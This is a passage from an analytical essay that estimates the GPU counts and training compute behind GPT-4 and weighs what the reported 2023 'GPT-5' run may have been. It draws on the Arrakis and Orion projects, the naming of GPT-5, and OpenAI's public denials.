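The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the inputs except the chip's top speed come from one leak, and whoever compiled the leak may have calculated some of the figures from the others.

SemiAnalysis later lowered its estimate to about 20,000 A100s in *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), keeping the same total compute and the same 90 to 100 days. Those chips would have had to run at about 42 per cent of their top speed, slightly more than the 40 per cent that Patel and Nishball gave for comparable 16-bit training on the newer H100s. The range of 20,000 to 25,000 therefore reflects one firm's uncertainty, not two independent estimates.

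As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOPs per parameter per token. Patel and Wong wrote that GPT-4 was sparse, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the rule should count only those. Patel and Nishball gave GPT-4 1.8 trillion parameters, and the Wall Street Journal estimated its training text at 13 trillion tokens, in a passage that Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* quotes. With that much text, a total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOPs implies about 280 billion parameters in use at a time, or 15 per cent of the model. Counting every parameter would give 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, more than six times that total.

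Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave partly separate evidence at the company's conference in March 2024. *The NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote Live Blog* (Smith and Bonshor, 2024) reported him as saying that the largest current model had 1.8 trillion parameters. A GPU performing 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second would need 30 billion seconds to train it. That comes to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 40 per cent above SemiAnalysis's total, and ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* reported the same figure. AIwire (2024) identified the model as GPT-4.

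Huang said that 8,000 GPUs of the H100's generation could do the job in 90 days, but he did not say how many A100s OpenAI had used. One estimate is that an H100 trains models about 2.3 times as fast as an A100. Josh You, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI whom Transformer interviewed, estimates about three times. Huang's 8,000 GPUs would therefore match 18,000 to 24,000 A100s, which is close to SemiAnalysis's range. Nvidia made the chips, so Huang was better placed to know than any bank, but he may have taken the figure of 1.8 trillion parameters from public estimates because it made a convenient example.

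Morgan Stanley's number appeared five months before SemiAnalysis's. Patel and Wong could have taken 25,000 from the note, or both firms could have heard it from the same people, so the two figures don't necessarily confirm each other. But the cluster had very probably grown well beyond the 10,000 GPUs that Microsoft announced in 2020. A run of GPT-4's size would have taken about eight months on those 10,000 alone.

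OpenAI did disclose, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), that the run ended in August 2022, well before the Morgan Stanley note. If the run lasted 90 to 100 days, a figure that Epoch AI was still using in December 2025, it began between late April and late May. (Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site could by then have done about 70 such runs in the same time.)

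### Too few GPUs for a model called GPT-5

The hardware that closely matches GPT-4's was much too small for the successor most people expected. OpenAI had multiplied its training compute by about 100 with each whole version number, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have taken 25,000 A100s about 26 years. Even a tenfold increase would have taken more than two and a half years, whereas the analysts expected the run to take "multiple months".

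OpenAI could have added GPUs during the run, or used the name GPT-5 for a model with a better design but no extra compute. It did something like the second in 2025, but with training methods that researchers developed around September 2024. In February 2023, OpenAI could have used 25,000 A100s to train another model of about GPT-4's size within a few months, and it was planning one.

### Arrakis and Orion

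OpenAI named that project Arrakis, after the desert planet in *Dune*. The Information, a technology news site, reported in October 2023 that engineers had begun work on it in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT became popular. They wanted a model that could run the chatbot more cheaply than GPT-4. Success would also have shown Microsoft, which was finishing negotiations over a $10 billion investment, how quickly OpenAI could produce successive large models. By mid-2023 OpenAI had cancelled the launch because Arrakis ran less efficiently than expected. The failure disappointed some Microsoft executives, according to Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's winning streak falters with reported failure of 'Arrakis' project*.

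The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled "Arrakis", its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model*, which relays The Information's reporting, says that OpenAI began training Arrakis in the spring of 2023. The model was meant to be as capable as GPT-4 but to save money through a sparse design. The team soon saw that it was not good enough, spent a month trying to fix it, and then lost the support of OpenAI's leaders. The sparse design had worked in early tests but failed in the larger model, for reasons that remain unclear.

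Seetharaman (2024), in the Wall Street Journal article *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, gave Arrakis a different date and a more ambitious purpose. The article described OpenAI's struggle to build GPT-5, code-named Orion, and reported that Arrakis was a training run begun in mid-2023 that also tested a new design for Orion. According to the article, the run was so slow that a larger one would have taken an extremely long time and cost far too much.

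A run that started in May and failed by July would roughly fit both accounts. Where they conflict, The Information's dates are probably more reliable, since it published within months of the events and the Journal wrote almost a year and a half later. Neither account has the main run starting as early as February.

GPT-5 remained in preparation for the rest of 2023. In October, according to Meyer, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, spoke of it as an upcoming model that might still make things up. In November, Altman told the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5 but gave no release date. He said its abilities would be a "guessing game" until "we go train that model". The same month, an official at DARPA, the US defence research agency, said OpenAI hadn't really started training GPT-5 and blamed slow deliveries of H100s.

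On 28 May 2024, OpenAI announced that it had recently begun training its "next frontier model". The Journal also reported a large Orion run that month, which it said OpenAI had expected to last until November. Epoch AI estimates that the final run for this model used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and probably lasted from May to September. Even the low figure is equivalent to about 92,000 A100s, nearly four times the size of the cluster in the Morgan Stanley note.

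The results disappointed OpenAI. Orion handled some language tasks better than GPT-4 but was not significantly better at coding and mathematics, according to press reports summarised in Kahn's *The $19.6 billion pivot* (2025). Altman announced in February 2025 that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5, and it did so on 27 February. Kahn's *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (2025) reported that the model's capabilities already lagged behind those of competitors. OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT-4.5* that it had trained the model on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers.

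In a recorded discussion of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI staff member recalled starting the project "basically two years ago or so", according to Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), a set of notes on the discussion, is dated 12 April 2025, so the project began around the spring of 2023. The speaker added that the team had known "a big new cluster" was coming online. Because the team was planning for hardware that OpenAI did not yet have, early Orion work is a poor match for a run already under way on A100s.

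### What the name GPT-5 meant

OpenAI at first intended Orion to be GPT-5, two former employees told Kahn. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. Executives would decide largely on "gut feelings" whether Orion was smart enough to be called GPT-5, according to the Journal passage that Slashdot quoted. Altman said in 2024 that OpenAI had also considered the name for o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 on 7 August 2025.

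Epoch AI concluded that that model very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Developers first train a model to predict text (pre-training), then improve its behaviour with further training (post-training). Until 2024, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind o1 and similar models made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now match the performance that previously required $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model, partly because competition left it little time to do the same with a larger one.

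The comparison covers only the final training runs. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. Still, the comparison means that the size of a training run was never a reliable guide to which model OpenAI would call GPT-5.

In early 2023, "GPT-5" referred to whatever OpenAI's next big advance turned out to be. The analysts could only have meant a project that someone expected to be called GPT-5, because the methods that made the model released in August 2025 possible did not exist yet.

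### What the analysts may have heard

Morgan Stanley may have been wrong. A forecaster on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site called the claim a fluke and said GPT-5 was not in training, which appears to have been right, judging from later reports. Former employees and other insiders have since described OpenAI's delays in some detail, and none is on record as mentioning a GPT-5 run in February 2023.

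Morgan Stanley's figure of 25,000 GPUs, mostly A100s, agrees with the upper end of later estimates for GPT-4, while two other firms had guessed 10,000 for OpenAI's training. This makes the number harder to dismiss as a fluke. A month before OpenAI announced GPT-4, the analysts also correctly wrote that the company had already trained it. They did not necessarily have inside information, because SemiAnalysis had discussed GPT-4's design and training costs in January, but the claim suggests that they or their contact were following the subject closely.

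Another possibility is that the analysts were describing GPT-4 but called it GPT-5. The hardware and the length of the run both fit GPT-4. In the longer text, the analysts called GPT-5 "the current version of the model", which is an odd phrase for an unfinished model and more natural for the unnamed one that Microsoft had just put into Bing. Someone who counted ChatGPT's model as GPT-4 would have called the next one GPT-5.

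However, the analysts listed GPT-4 separately, among the models OpenAI had already trained. This explanation works only if they misnumbered two models and were half a year late, since GPT-4's training had ended in August. OpenAI did keep adjusting GPT-4 until its release, but that work would hardly have needed 25,000 GPUs for months.

The analysts may instead have picked up early news of Arrakis. Engineers had been working on it for two or three months when the note came out, and a model meant to match GPT-4 could plausibly have run on GPT-4's cluster. Microsoft had an interest in the project, so people outside OpenAI knew about it. A contact may have said that OpenAI's next model would use the same machines without giving a version number, and an analyst who knew that GPT-4 was finished would naturally have assumed the model was GPT-5.

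This explanation also accounts for the note's switch between "will be trained" and "is being trained". The future tense would have been right for Arrakis in February if training began in the spring. The explanation seems the most likely of the three because it assumes the analysts made two mistakes, a premature date and a wrong name, which is fewer than the GPT-4 explanation assumes. But there is no public evidence that the analysts had heard of Arrakis, and no one has reported how many GPUs it used.

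### Arrakis and OpenAI's denials

If The Decoder's dates are right, OpenAI was probably training a new large model when it made at least one of its denials that spring. Anyone who took the denials to mean that OpenAI had no large run in progress or planned would have been mistaken.

Altman's Senate testimony was still accurate if Arrakis was, as The Information described it, a cheaper equivalent of GPT-4. Such a model would not have broken the pause letter's terms either. OpenAI could have mentioned it without conceding anything to the letter's authors, although doing so would have revealed an unannounced product to competitors.

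The Journal's account is harder to square with Altman's testimony. A mid-2023 run that tested a design for Orion, the model then intended to be GPT-5, would have fallen within the six months his testimony covered. The Journal also reported at least two large runs for Orion, and this may have been one of them. If OpenAI had scheduled the mid-2023 run before the hearing as its first serious attempt at GPT-5, Altman's answer was misleading.

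However, testing a design is different from training the model that will use it, and OpenAI had been developing Arrakis as a product in its own right since 2022. It is also unclear when anyone at the company first connected the run with Orion. They may have done so only after the run failed, when Arrakis was mainly useful as a lesson for the next model. In his remark to the Financial Times, three days before the six months were up, Altman still placed GPT-5's training in the future.
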